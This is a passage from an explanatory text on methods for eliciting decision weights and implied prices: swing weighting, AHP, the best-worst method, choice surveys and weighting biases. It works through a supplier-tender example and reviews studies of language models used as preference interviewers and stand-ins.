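The analyst describes an imaginary bid at the worst end of every range. It costs 1.4 million euros, with 12% of deliveries late and 2,500 tonnes of emissions. The director may move one objective to its best level, and chooses cost. This change, or swing, scores 100. The director thinks cutting late deliveries from 12% to 2% would be worth 60% as much as the swing in cost, so it scores 60. The swing in emissions scores 40. Dividing each score by their sum, 200, gives weights of 0.50 for cost, 0.30 for late deliveries and 0.20 for emissions.

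The analyst can calculate prices directly from the scores. For example, a score of 40 means that 2,000 tonnes of emissions are worth 40% of the 400,000-euro cost range, or 80 euros a tonne.

A group can do the same exercise in a workshop, where a facilitator looks for agreement on each swing and notes any disagreements for later. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends setting aside at least half a day for all but the simplest workshops.

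The main weakness of swing weighting is that people use only a few numbers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had 407 people, mostly students, weight the criteria they would use to choose a job. In swing weighting, 62% gave only multiples of ten, and just 2% gave any score below 10. Rounding does little harm in the purchasing example. A score of 40 could mean anything from 35 to 45, which puts the price of emissions at 70 to 90 euros a tonne, and B wins across that whole range. The reluctance to go below 10 matters more, because it would keep the price at 20 euros a tonne or more, even for a director who thought it should be 5.

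The score of 100 may also pull the other scores up. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Jafar Rezaei in which the correct weights were known. People using swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

### Trade-off questions

The analyst can avoid scores by asking for amounts. Suppose supplier X charges 1.4 million euros and delivers 2% of orders late, while supplier Y delivers 12% late. Both emit 2,500 tonnes. The analyst asks the director what Y would have to charge for the two to be equally good. If the director says 1.16 million, a saving of 240,000 euros makes up for ten percentage points of lateness. That saving is 0.6 of the cost range, so the weight on lateness is 0.6 times the weight on cost.

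A second question compares a supplier that emits 500 tonnes and charges 1.4 million with one that emits 2,500 tonnes, with 12% of deliveries late in both cases. The director would want the second supplier to charge 1.24 million, so the weight on emissions is 0.4 times the weight on cost. The three weights must sum to 1, which gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 again. In general,

wₖ = w_B × v_B(x)

where B is the most important objective, x is the level of B at which the two options are equally good, and v_B is the function that turns this level into a score. The analyst therefore needs to know the shape of v_B first, which is easy here because cost has straight-line scoring.

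These questions make it hard to ignore the ranges, but they are demanding. People may also start from the worst level, here 1.4 million euros, and not move far enough from it, which psychologists call anchoring. If the director stops at 1.2 million, a point of lateness seems to be worth only 20,000 euros.

Asking in the other direction reverses the error. The analyst could ask how far lateness would have to fall from 12% to match the value of cutting emissions from 2,500 to 500 tonnes. At 24,000 euros a point and 80 euros a tonne, the answer should be about 5.3%. A director who stops too early, at 6%, values six points of lateness at 160,000 euros, or about 26,700 euros a point.

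Sun and colleagues found this pattern among 336 people in six European countries who imagined choosing an apartment by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each person answered questions in both directions. Their second-ranked objective received an average weight of 0.27 when they adjusted their top-ranked objective, and 0.33 when they matched the full swing in their lowest-ranked one. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66.

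Sun and colleagues also tested the best–worst trade-off, which combines both sets of answers. It gave the middle objective a weight of 0.30, and they concluded that it reduces the bias. But with three objectives, the method always produces a compromise between the two sets. The experiment shows that the two sets lead to different weights, but not that the compromise is closer to what people want. The second set of questions is still worthwhile because it reveals the difference and lets the respondent resolve it.

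### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s, and it remains very popular. Respondents compare two objectives at a time and say which is more important and by how much. The usual scale runs from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), with 3 for "slightly", 5 for "strongly" and 7 for "very strongly". Suppose the director says that cost is slightly more important than lateness and strongly more important than emissions, and that lateness is slightly more important than emissions.

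| | Cost | Late deliveries | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Late deliveries | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Emissions | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights come from the principal eigenvector of this table. That is the set of weights w for which multiplying the table A by w gives the same weights back, all multiplied by one number, λ:

Aw = λw

With three objectives, a shortcut gives the same result. The analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root of each product, which gives 2.47, 1.00 and 0.41. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

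The director's answers do not quite fit together. If cost matters three times as much as lateness, and lateness three times as much as emissions, cost should matter nine times as much as emissions rather than five. Saaty's consistency ratio (CR) measures such gaps:

CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

Here n is the number of objectives, and RI is the average value of the bracketed term across tables filled in at random. For three objectives, RI is about 0.58. Perfectly consistent answers give λ = n and a ratio of zero. The director's table has a λ of 3.039 and a ratio of 0.03, well below Saaty's usual limit of 0.10.

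A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. These weights imply a price of about 16,200 euros per point of lateness and 33 euros per tonne of emissions, and A wins by 0.61 to 0.59. The director never stated either price and was answering questions that did not include the ranges.

The result also depends on the number assigned to each phrase. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested a "balanced" scale on which "slightly" means 1.5 and "strongly" means 2.33. On that scale, the director's answers give weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The prices rise to about 26,400 and 87 euros, and B wins. Participants used most of the phrases about equally often on both scales, which suggests that they chose words without thinking about the numbers. On average, they made their top criterion almost four times as important as their second on Saaty's scale, 2.2 to 2.4 times on the balanced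 scale, and only 1.2 to 1.5 times when they used swing weighting.

Another objection is to the requirement in Saaty's original version that the options' scores on each objective add up to 1. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding a copy of one option can then reverse the order of the others. This can happen to the manufacturer even with the original weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the analyst rescales the three bids' scores in this way, B leads with 0.355, ahead of A with 0.335 and C with 0.310. If a fourth supplier then submits a bid identical to C, A overtakes B by 0.281 to 0.274. The copy takes a large share of the total for lateness and emissions, where C is strong, so B's lead over A on those objectives shrinks. A's lead on cost shrinks much less.

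Saaty replied that such reversals can be reasonable. For example, someone may like a hat less after seeing other people wearing the same one, because part of its appeal was its rarity. He also offered a second version, the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best option's score, so that adding a copy of an option does not change the ranking of the others.

The reply works for hats, but a second offer like C gives the manufacturer no reason to prefer A to B. The ideal mode would fix this case, but its scores still change whenever a new bid becomes the best on some objective. An organization that already uses AHP would do better to keep the comparisons, but ask about swings instead of general importance and score the bids on fixed ranges.

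### The best-worst method

AHP needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n objectives, which is 3 for three objectives but 28 for eight. Rezaei's best-worst method, published in 2015, reduces this to 2n − 3, or 13 for eight objectives. The respondent picks the most and least important objectives, then compares the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important.

Suppose the director says that cost matters 2 times as much as lateness and 3 times as much as emissions, and that lateness matters 2 times as much as emissions. No set of weights fits all three ratios, so the analyst looks for weights that make the largest error, ξ, as small as possible:

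|w_B / wⱼ − a_Bj| ≤ ξ and |wⱼ / w_W − a_jW| ≤ ξ for every objective j

B and W are the most and least important objectives, and each a is a ratio that the respondent stated. The smallest possible ξ here is 0.21, with weights of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. These weights imply about 22,300 euros for a point of lateness and 62 euros for a tonne of emissions.

According to Sun and colleagues, this method spreads weights out more than swing weighting, perhaps because respondents compare from both ends. That should help if swing weighting makes weights too similar. But the method has the same weakness as AHP when the questions are about importance. With only three objectives, it also needs as many comparisons as AHP, since both methods use the same three.

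### What a ranking alone gives

Some people will rank objectives but refuse to say how much more one matters than another. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, reviews formulas that turn a ranking into weights. The best known, rank-order centroid, averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. The objective in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

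With three objectives, the most extreme weights that fit the ranking are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the centroid is their average. Two older, simpler formulas are rank-sum, which sets weights proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and rank-reciprocal, which sets them proportional to 1, ½ and ⅓. The three formulas give different weights if the director ranks the swings in cost, lateness and emissions in that order.

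| Formula | Weights | Lateness, € per point | Emissions, € per tonne | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 18,200 | 36 | A and B tie at 0.594 |
| Rank-sum | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 26,700 | 67 | B |
| Rank-reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 20,000 | 67 | B |

Under the centroid formula, A and B tie, so an agent's tie-breaking rule would determine who gets the contract. The price of emissions also falls from 80 to 36 euros a tonne, although the director's views have not changed. The formula uses assumptions to fill in everything the ranking left open, and those assumptions favour whatever is ranked first.

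In early simulations, centroid weights picked the best option more often than the other two formulas, though Danielson reports that newer formulas do better. Such simulations have to assume how people's true weights are distributed, which an analyst with only a ranking doesn't know. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, centroid weights led to the same first choice of job as swing weighting for 77% of people. That may be high enough for deciding which objectives to cover in a longer interview, but it is too low for configuring an agent that signs contracts.

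Respondents can add some information by sorting cards, a method Jean Simos proposed in 1990. Each card names an objective, and the respondent puts blank cards between two objectives to show a larger gap in importance. The analyst still needs to know how much more the top card matters than the bottom one, and the cards do not show each objective's range unless someone writes it on them.

### Discrete-choice surveys

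A discrete-choice survey contains no questions about weights. Each person sees pairs of complete options, such as two bids with different costs, lateness and emissions, and picks one. The analyst then estimates the weights that best explain the choices, usually with a logit model:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_X − U_Y))

P is the probability of choosing X over Y, and U is an option's estimated value. Suppose the survey gives U = −cost/100,000 − 0.24 × lateness − 0.0008 × emissions, with cost in euros, lateness in percentage points and emissions in tonnes. Dividing the lateness and emissions coefficients by the cost coefficient gives the prices, which are 24,000 euros per percentage point of lateness and 80 euros per tonne of emissions. B's value is 0.64 higher than A's, so we would expect respondents to choose B about 65% of the time.

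People are used to choosing between two offers. The analyst can also design the pairs so that cheap bids are not always the late ones, a pattern that is harder to avoid when estimating weights from past awards. But each answer reveals little. Someone who picks B over A shows only that they value five points of lateness and 800 tonnes of emissions together at more than 120,000 euros. Seven directors answering ten questions each would give 70 choices, too few to learn much about any one director.

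An objective also tends to look more important when the survey shows it at more levels. Adding two levels can have about as much effect as tripling the objective's range, so every objective should have the same number of levels.

The method is most useful for large groups such as customers. They will know nothing about component suppliers, so the survey should offer them finished products with different prices, delivery times and emissions. The analyst must then work out how a late component affects a customer's delivery.

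### Weights that ignore the range

People tend to adjust their weights too little when a criterion's range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compares experiments using an index that is 0 if weights don't respond to the range and 1 if they respond as much as they should. The index averaged 0.34 in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments. In Fischer's, it was 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions.

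Even the adjustment of 0.62 that Fischer found for swing weighting may not be enough. In Monat's example, a buyer is choosing between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If scores run from the worst to the best of these three cars, the cheapest car wins, although neither of the others does worse than it on any other attribute. With the adjustment Fischer found, the cheapest car would still beat the most expensive by 5.07 to 4.94 out of ten. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

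Monat proposes fixing the ends of each range at levels the buyer considers very good and very bad, regardless of the options available, and then using ordinary importance weights. But the weights still have to match those ranges, so this does not solve the problem for a person who would give cost a weight of 0.50 whether its range ended at 1.4 or 1.6 million euros. The manufacturer should therefore show the ranges in every question.

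A respondent can also misjudge what a unit on a scale means. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, cite an experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to emissions compared with the illness they cause. The analyst should therefore explain how much harm a tonne of emissions does before asking how much avoiding it is worth.

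### Objectives that gain weight when split

Suppose the manufacturer splits its emissions objective into production emissions and transport emissions, whose ranges together cover the same 2,000 tonnes. The director again scores cost at 100 and lateness at 60, then gives production emissions 40 and transport emissions 30. Emissions now score 70 in total instead of 40. Splitting the objective has by itself raised the price of a tonne from 80 to 140 euros and given C the contract.

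Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt tested for this effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988). They gave people three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. People put significantly more weight on the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, but the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options, which is a point in favour of choice surveys.

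Splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it, according to an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001). Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) add in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that group averages can mislead, because they tend towards equal weights even when individuals' weights are far from equal. The effect of splitting is well established, but its size for a particular director is hard to predict.

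The opposite problem can arise when people first divide the weight among groups of objectives and then within each group. A group of two objectives and a group of five may get similar totals, which leaves less for each of the five. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from 61 real environmental and energy decisions. In 71% of the sets, the average objective in the smallest group had more weight than the average objective in the largest. There were no correct weights to compare against, so some of the small groups may have deserved their high weights. Still, the pattern is common enough to be a good reason for suspicion when one group has many more objectives than another.

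Training helps some people avoid the splitting bias, the tendency to give a topic more weight when it has more sub-topics. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, taught students and local residents about the bias before they weighted objectives for managing a lake and river. Most of the students avoided it, but nearly all the residents still showed it. Hämäläinen and Alaja therefore recommend balancing the list of objectives. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, instead correct the weights afterwards, using a model that assumes people start from equal weights and adjust too little. The correction depends on that assumption, so an analyst should show respondents the corrected weights before using them.

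A simpler check is to also ask about the whole group. If the director says that cutting all emissions from 2,500 to 500 tonnes is worth 40% of the cost swing, but gives the two parts 40 and 30, the analyst can point out the difference and ask which answer is right.

### One person, several sets of weights

The same person often gets different weights from different methods. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models*, had 70 people use several methods, with money as an incentive to take care. The weights differed systematically, but most methods predicted people's judgements of twenty pairs about equally well, and only equal weights did clearly worse.

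In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, each of the 407 people used five methods: AHP, direct weighting, swing weighting, trade-off questions and SMART, in which people give the least important criterion 10 points and work upwards. All five methods picked the same job for 69% of people and ranked all three jobs in the same order for 56%. This is fairly reassuring for someone making one decision with an analyst's help, but for nearly a third of people the first choice depended on the method. If an agent applies one set of weights to hundreds of tenders, many of them will be close, and any error in the weights will bias all of those close decisions in the same direction.

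Trade-off questions were not a gold standard. Only 36 of 373 people answered them with perfect consistency, and all 36 had called every criterion equally important. Another 35 gave answers that implied zero weight on some criterion. Part of the problem was that people had to adjust things like job security that have no natural unit. The manufacturer's questions are easier in this respect because people can answer them in euros, percentages and tonnes.

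Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method and asking more questions than are needed to calculate the weights. For the manufacturer, this could mean swing weighting followed by two or three trade-off questions. If the swing scores imply 24,000 euros for a point of lateness and the trade-off answers imply 15,000, the respondent should see both figures and explain the difference. Averaging the figures would hide a misunderstanding that might take five minutes to clear up.

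### Choosing a method

The times below are rough estimates for one person with a short list of objectives, and don't include time spent explaining what the objectives mean. For comparison, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants took about half an hour to complete the whole experiment online without help.

| Method | Answers for 3 / 8 objectives | Time | Precision | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 2 / 7 scores after ranking | 10–20 minutes | Moderate, with rounding to tens | Directors, workshops |
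| Trade-off questions | 2 / 7, or 3 / 13 in both directions | 20–40 minutes | High if the respondent can handle them | Staff who know the costs |
| AHP | 3 / 28 comparisons | 10–40 minutes | Depends heavily on the scale | Organizations that already use it |
| Best-worst method | 3 / 13 comparisons | 10–20 minutes | Moderate | Longer lists |
| Ranking alone | One ranking | 5 minutes | Low | Screening objectives |
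| Discrete-choice survey | About 10 choices each, from many people | 10–15 minutes | Good for a large group, poor for one person | Customers, large workforces |

The production manager, who has the stoppage records, can answer trade-off questions about lateness directly in euros. Directors will probably find swing weighting easier, and it takes little of their time. If the manufacturer wants to know what thousands of customers would pay for faster delivery or lower emissions, it should run a choice survey. It could interview a few customers first to check whether the survey covers what they care about. Adaptive questioning, in which each answer determines the next question, can shorten several of these methods.

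### Reading the prices back

Whichever method the analyst uses, the most important step is to convert the weights into prices and ask the respondent whether those prices are right. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind-farm study using Simos' cards in which one stakeholder gave public acceptance seven times the weight of investment costs. Acceptance varied by only one point on a ten-point scale, while costs varied by 117 million euros. With straight-line scoring, these weights implied that the stakeholder would spend 819 million euros to raise acceptance by one point. It is hard to believe that anyone meant this, and the analyst could probably have corrected it by stating the price. In another case they cite, two stakeholders were surprised when a low weight on economic objectives put the most expensive option first.

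Suppose the director has just finished the AHP comparisons, which gave weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The analyst explains that these weights imply the company would pay up to 16,200 euros a year to avoid a point of lateness and 33 euros to avoid a tonne of emissions. The director knows from the production manager that a point of lateness costs about 24,000 euros in stoppages, so the first price is too low. To check the second price, the analyst asks whether the company should pay 100,000 euros more for a bid that emits 2,000 tonnes less and is otherwise identical. The director says yes to 100,000 euros but no to 200,000, so avoiding a tonne is worth at least 50 euros but less than 100. After some discussion the director settles on 80, and the weights become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which moves the contract from A to B.

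The analyst's figure can itself act as an anchor, especially for a director who has no firm view and wants to finish the interview. Sun and colleagues describe "consider the opposite" as one of the most effective remedies for anchoring. The analyst would ask the director for one reason 33 euros might be too low and one reason it might be too high, then invite a revision.

It also helps to show which bids would win under the weights. The British supplement recommends checking that the resulting order of options matches what the group expected. The check should use past or invented bids, so that nobody can adjust an answer to favour a supplier in a live tender.

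## Inferring weights from choices and conversation

The director in the last section had to say what punctuality and lower emissions were worth. An analyst can also infer these values from contracts the manufacturer has already awarded or from choices people make between hypothetical bids. Most people find it easier to choose between offers than to put a price on the differences between them, but the analyst then has to assume more about why they chose as they did.

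### What one award reveals

Compared with bid A, bid B scores 0.3 lower on cost, 0.5 higher on late deliveries and 0.4 higher on emissions. If the manufacturer picks B, and the additive model describes how it chooses, then

0.5w_late + 0.4w_emissions > 0.3w_cost

Weights of 0.70 on cost, 0.20 on late deliveries and 0.10 on emissions fail this test, because the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.21. If every set of weights is equally likely at the start, choosing B over A rules out 16% of them. Choosing B over C as well means 0.3w_cost > 0.1w_late + 0.35w_emissions, and about 19% of the original sets pass both tests.

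One award therefore rules out about four-fifths of the possible weights, but the remaining weights still allow a wide range of prices. A manufacturer that picks B might value a tonne of emissions at anything up to 171 euros and a point of lateness at anything up to 120,000 euros, though not in every combination.

The inequalities also assume that nobody makes mistakes. The logit model from the choice surveys relaxes this:

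P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(V_B − V_A)))

κ measures how reliably a person picks the bid with the higher value. With the original weights, B's value is 0.08 higher than A's. A buyer with κ = 8 would choose B 65% of the time, and a buyer with κ = 40 would choose it 96% of the time.

Bayesian elicitation uses these probabilities to update how likely each candidate set of weights is. The analyst gives each candidate a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance that someone with those weights would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are only two candidates, the original weights and a second set of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and both are equally likely at the start. After one choice of B over A, the probability of the original weights rises to 94% if κ is 40, but only to 64% if κ is 8. The analyst needs more choices when κ is low, because each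 careless choice is weaker evidence.

### Picking the next question

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. The usual rule is to pick the question q with the largest expected information gain:

Gain(q) = H(W) − Σ P(y | q) H(W | y, q)

H(W) is the entropy of the weights, which measures how uncertain the analyst is about them. It is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates. The sum runs over the possible answers y and gives the uncertainty the analyst expects to remain after hearing the answer.

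Suppose the price of lateness is settled at 24,000 euros, and the price of emissions could equally well be anything from 0 to 160 euros a tonne. Asking the director to choose between B and C shows only whether the price of emissions is above 137 euros. The director will probably pick B, which leaves a range of 0 to 137 euros. A choice between two bids that break even at 80 euros would halve the range whatever the answer. Its expected information gain is 1 bit, compared with 0.59 for the choice between B and C. If the director makes no mistakes, five such questions narrow the price to a range 5 euros wide.

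When respondents make mistakes, the size of the differences between bids matters too. A bid that costs 10,000 euros more and emits 125 tonnes less breaks even at 80 euros per tonne, and so does one that costs 120,000 euros more and emits 1,500 tonnes less. A director whose true price is 120 euros per tonne, and who is as error-prone as the respondents in the earlier survey example, would choose the cleaner bid 51% of the time in the small comparison and 65% in the large one. In the small comparison, everyone chooses almost at random, so the answer is hard to predict and provides almost no information about a director's price.

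*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty sampling and information gain. Uncertainty sampling selects questions about the criterion with the least predictable answer, while information gain also counts what the answer reveals about the person's other preferences. If directors who pay a lot for punctuality usually pay little for lower emissions, one answer about punctuality narrows the estimates of both prices.

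Language models have made these methods easier to use. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a system called OPEN, in which a language model lists the features that might matter, a Bayesian model chooses the most informative pair of options, and the language model then puts the question into ordinary words. When used to learn what people liked to read, OPEN did better than a language model or a Bayesian method alone.

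*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to other kinds of question. The system can ask about rules, which an organization could use as hard limits, and can interpret free-text remarks. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and prioritizes questions that reduce uncertainty about how the options rank. That is sensible for a single tender, where asking the director whether a tonne is worth 60 or 90 euros would waste time if B wins either way. But an agent that will handle hundreds of tenders needs questions based on the whole range of likely bids.

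Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the difference in value between an investor's best portfolio and the one the system recommended. After one question, average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five questions, the system's average regret fell to 0.038. With further questions, regret fluctuated for some investors, and a version restricted to pairwise choices ended up with lower regret for two of them. The test also favoured the system, because a language model played the investors and their hidden preferences were linear, as the system assumes. The results suggest that about five good questions can be enough when the system's model of preferences is right, but real directors' preferences may not fit it.

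### Regression on past judgements

Policy capturing infers weights from a larger set of judgements. A buyer rates a few dozen real or invented bids from 0 to 100, and the analyst finds the equation that best predicts the ratings:

rating = a − b₁ × cost − b₂ × lateness − b₃ × emissions

Suppose the rating falls by 1 point for every extra 5,000 euros, by 4 points for each point of lateness and by 1 point for every 100 tonnes of emissions. The buyer is then treating a point of lateness like an extra 20,000 euros and a tonne of emissions like an extra 50 euros. If the records show only who won each contract, the analyst can fit a logit model to the awards.

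Some decisions make sense only as part of a sequence. For example, a buyer might place a small order with a second supplier every year, at an extra cost of 30,000 euros. Each order looks wasteful on its own, but over several years the orders may pay for themselves because the main supplier can't raise its price without losing business.

Inverse reinforcement learning is designed for such cases. Reinforcement learning trains software to earn as much reward as possible, and the inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain behaviour someone has observed. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of scores, and the analyst looks for weights w such that

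w · μ(buyer) ≥ w · μ(π) for every alternative policy π

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, μ is the list of total scores it earns over time on average, and the dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. This extends the comparison of B with A from single bids to whole courses of action. It is much harder because the analyst must predict what would have happened under policies the buyer never tried. Many rewards can also explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything always does, since it makes all policies equally good. The analyst therefore needs further assumptions to choose among the possible rewards.

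### What was done and what anyone would endorse

The main objection to all these methods is that past decisions reflect an organization's biases, which it may not want an agent to repeat. Suppose buyers will pay an extra 50,000 euros to keep a supplier they know, and familiar suppliers' late-delivery rates are 2.5 percentage points lower than new ones'. If the records do not show which suppliers were familiar, and lateness varies little otherwise, a regression will overestimate what buyers would pay for each percentage point reduction in late deliveries by about 20,000 euros. An agent using that estimate would overpay for punctuality even when no familiar supplier was bidding. Data on more awards would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

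Past decisions also depended on which options were available. If no supplier ever offered to cut emissions for less than 200 euros a tonne, and the manufacturer never accepted an offer, the records show only that it was willing to pay less than 200. A buyer may also have chosen supplier A because supplier B was over budget that quarter. An algorithm that has to produce a single figure will fill these gaps with built-in assumptions.

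Inferred weights can still serve as a draft. The analyst might tell the board that past awards imply 30 euros a tonne, show it the awards that most influenced the estimate, and ask whether it wants to keep that price. The board can then correct for favouritism or missing options, which an algorithm could not do from the records alone. Tiwari and colleagues' system includes a similar step. The system extracts rules about groups of investors from survey data and turns each into an English sentence. A developer can then accept, edit or drop each rule before it affects anyone. For a purchasing agent, the reviewer should be whoever has the authority to set the weights.

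The board's approval means little if directors accept whatever number they see. They may be especially prone to anchor on a figure calculated from the company's own records, because it looks objective. The analyst should ask directors for their own figures before showing them the draft, and have them explain any large difference.

### Language models as interviewers

A language model can interview people in ordinary language, at any hour and for very little money. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) did much to start this line of research. In the study, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they liked, when it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counted as a valid email address. It then used the conversation to predict each person's answers to new cases. The 388 participants included comparison groups who wrote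 a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

In six of ten comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions, and people generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing. Some of these differences were not statistically significant. The written descriptions were not always reliable. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, a director who writes "we never pay extra for speed" may accept a higher bid for faster delivery in the next tender.

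Longer interviews have not reliably produced better predictions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour on subjects chosen from psychology. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person led to no better predictions than fixed ones.

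For 85% of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, the transcript contained nothing that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. Participants had described their values and fears in general terms, which helped somewhat in guessing their personality type but did not show what they would choose in the dilemmas. This probably explains much of the contrast with Li and colleagues, whose interviewer asked about the same kind of decision it later had to predict. The sample of 46 people is small, but a plausible practical lesson is that five minutes comparing pairs of bids with a director is likely to be more useful than an hour discussing their leadership philosophy.

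Open conversation is more useful for finding objectives that the organization has missed. In the preregistered study *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), an AI moderator interviewed 139 consumers, another 154 completed a static interview, and professional moderators interviewed 24. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model meant to answer as that person would. Twins based on the AI interviews predicted people's reactions to marketing material better than twins given only demographic facts, but no better than those based on static interviews. The study concludes that AI moderation is most valuable for discovering what customers need.

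There is also evidence for inferring the weights with a formula rather than a language model. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fitted a linear utility function to each participant's choices. Among participants who had also explained their reasons in writing, the function correctly predicted 82.3% of further choices, compared with 79.2% for the best language model setup. Across the study, the function's accuracy rose to 93.6% when cases it rated as nearly equal were excluded. A language model could therefore interview the manufacturer's directors and explain the questions, while a linear utility function fitted to their choices provides the weights. The directors should still review the close cases themselves.

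### Language models as stand-ins

Instead of interviewing people, an organization could ask a language model to answer as a customer or a supplier's neighbour would. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) notes that such answers cost almost nothing to generate but vary in quality from question to question. For example, a model might correctly predict who would pay 4 dollars more for an oat-milk latte but give misleading answers about banning gas stoves. An organization with only synthetic answers cannot tell which ones are reliable.

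For weights, the size of a preference matters as much as its direction. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published political surveys with five language models, giving them the original participants' demographic details and the same choices between options with several features. The models closely matched how often people chose options with each feature. They often got the direction of a feature's effect right but were frequently wrong about its size, and none met the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices. Switching models often changed the estimates by more than the sampling error.

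An implied price is a ratio of two such effects, so it will be wrong if the stand-in overstates one of them. The manufacturer already knows that customers like fast delivery and low prices, so it learns nothing from a stand-in that gets only that right. Hung and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. But the published results may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated their performance.

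### A hospital run by role-playing agents

A study from October 2026 followed such stand-ins all the way to a decision. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked models to play a patient, a physician and an operations manager at a hospital with a minor injuries unit. Opening the unit for more hours a week shortens waits in the emergency department but uses more staff. The researchers took eleven configurations from an earlier simulation and had each agent choose between pairs of them, showing every pair in both orders. They estimated the trade-off from 24 pairs and tested it on the other 31, using this model:

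P(shorter wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_w Δw − θ_c Δc + γz)))

Δw is the advantage in waiting time and Δc is the number of extra opening hours, both rescaled. z is 1 if the option with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second, so γ measures any preference for the first option. The weight on waiting is θ_w / (θ_w + θ_c).

The researchers re-estimated each weight on 1,000 simulated sets of choices to measure its uncertainty. They then selected one configuration using the average of these estimates and another using a robust rule, which picks the configuration with the best worst-case score across the plausible weights. They used the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, which are small enough to run locally.

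| Model and role | Weight on waiting (95% interval) | Same choice in both orders | Weekly opening hours, average / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B patient | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | 26% | 56 / 46 |
| 9B physician | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 19% | 56 / 46 |
| 9B operations | 1.00 (0.55–1.00) | 23% | 74 / 48 |
| 27B patient | 0.75 (0.71–1.00) | 35% | 74 / 56 |
| 27B physician | 0.72 (0.67–1.00) | 29% | 56 / 56 |
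| 27B operations | 0.64 (0.58–0.80) | 61% | 56 / 48 |

The smaller model mostly chose whichever option came first. A rule that always predicted "Option 1" was right 86 to 90% of the time, and adding the waiting times and opening hours did not make it more accurate. In a separate test, the smaller model sometimes picked an option that was worse on both measures. The calculation still produced weights for this model, and someone who saw only a weight of 0.70 would have had no reason to doubt it. Repeating the questions would not necessarily have exposed the problem, because across both models the agents gave the same answer 75 to 90% of the time when the options stayed in the same order.

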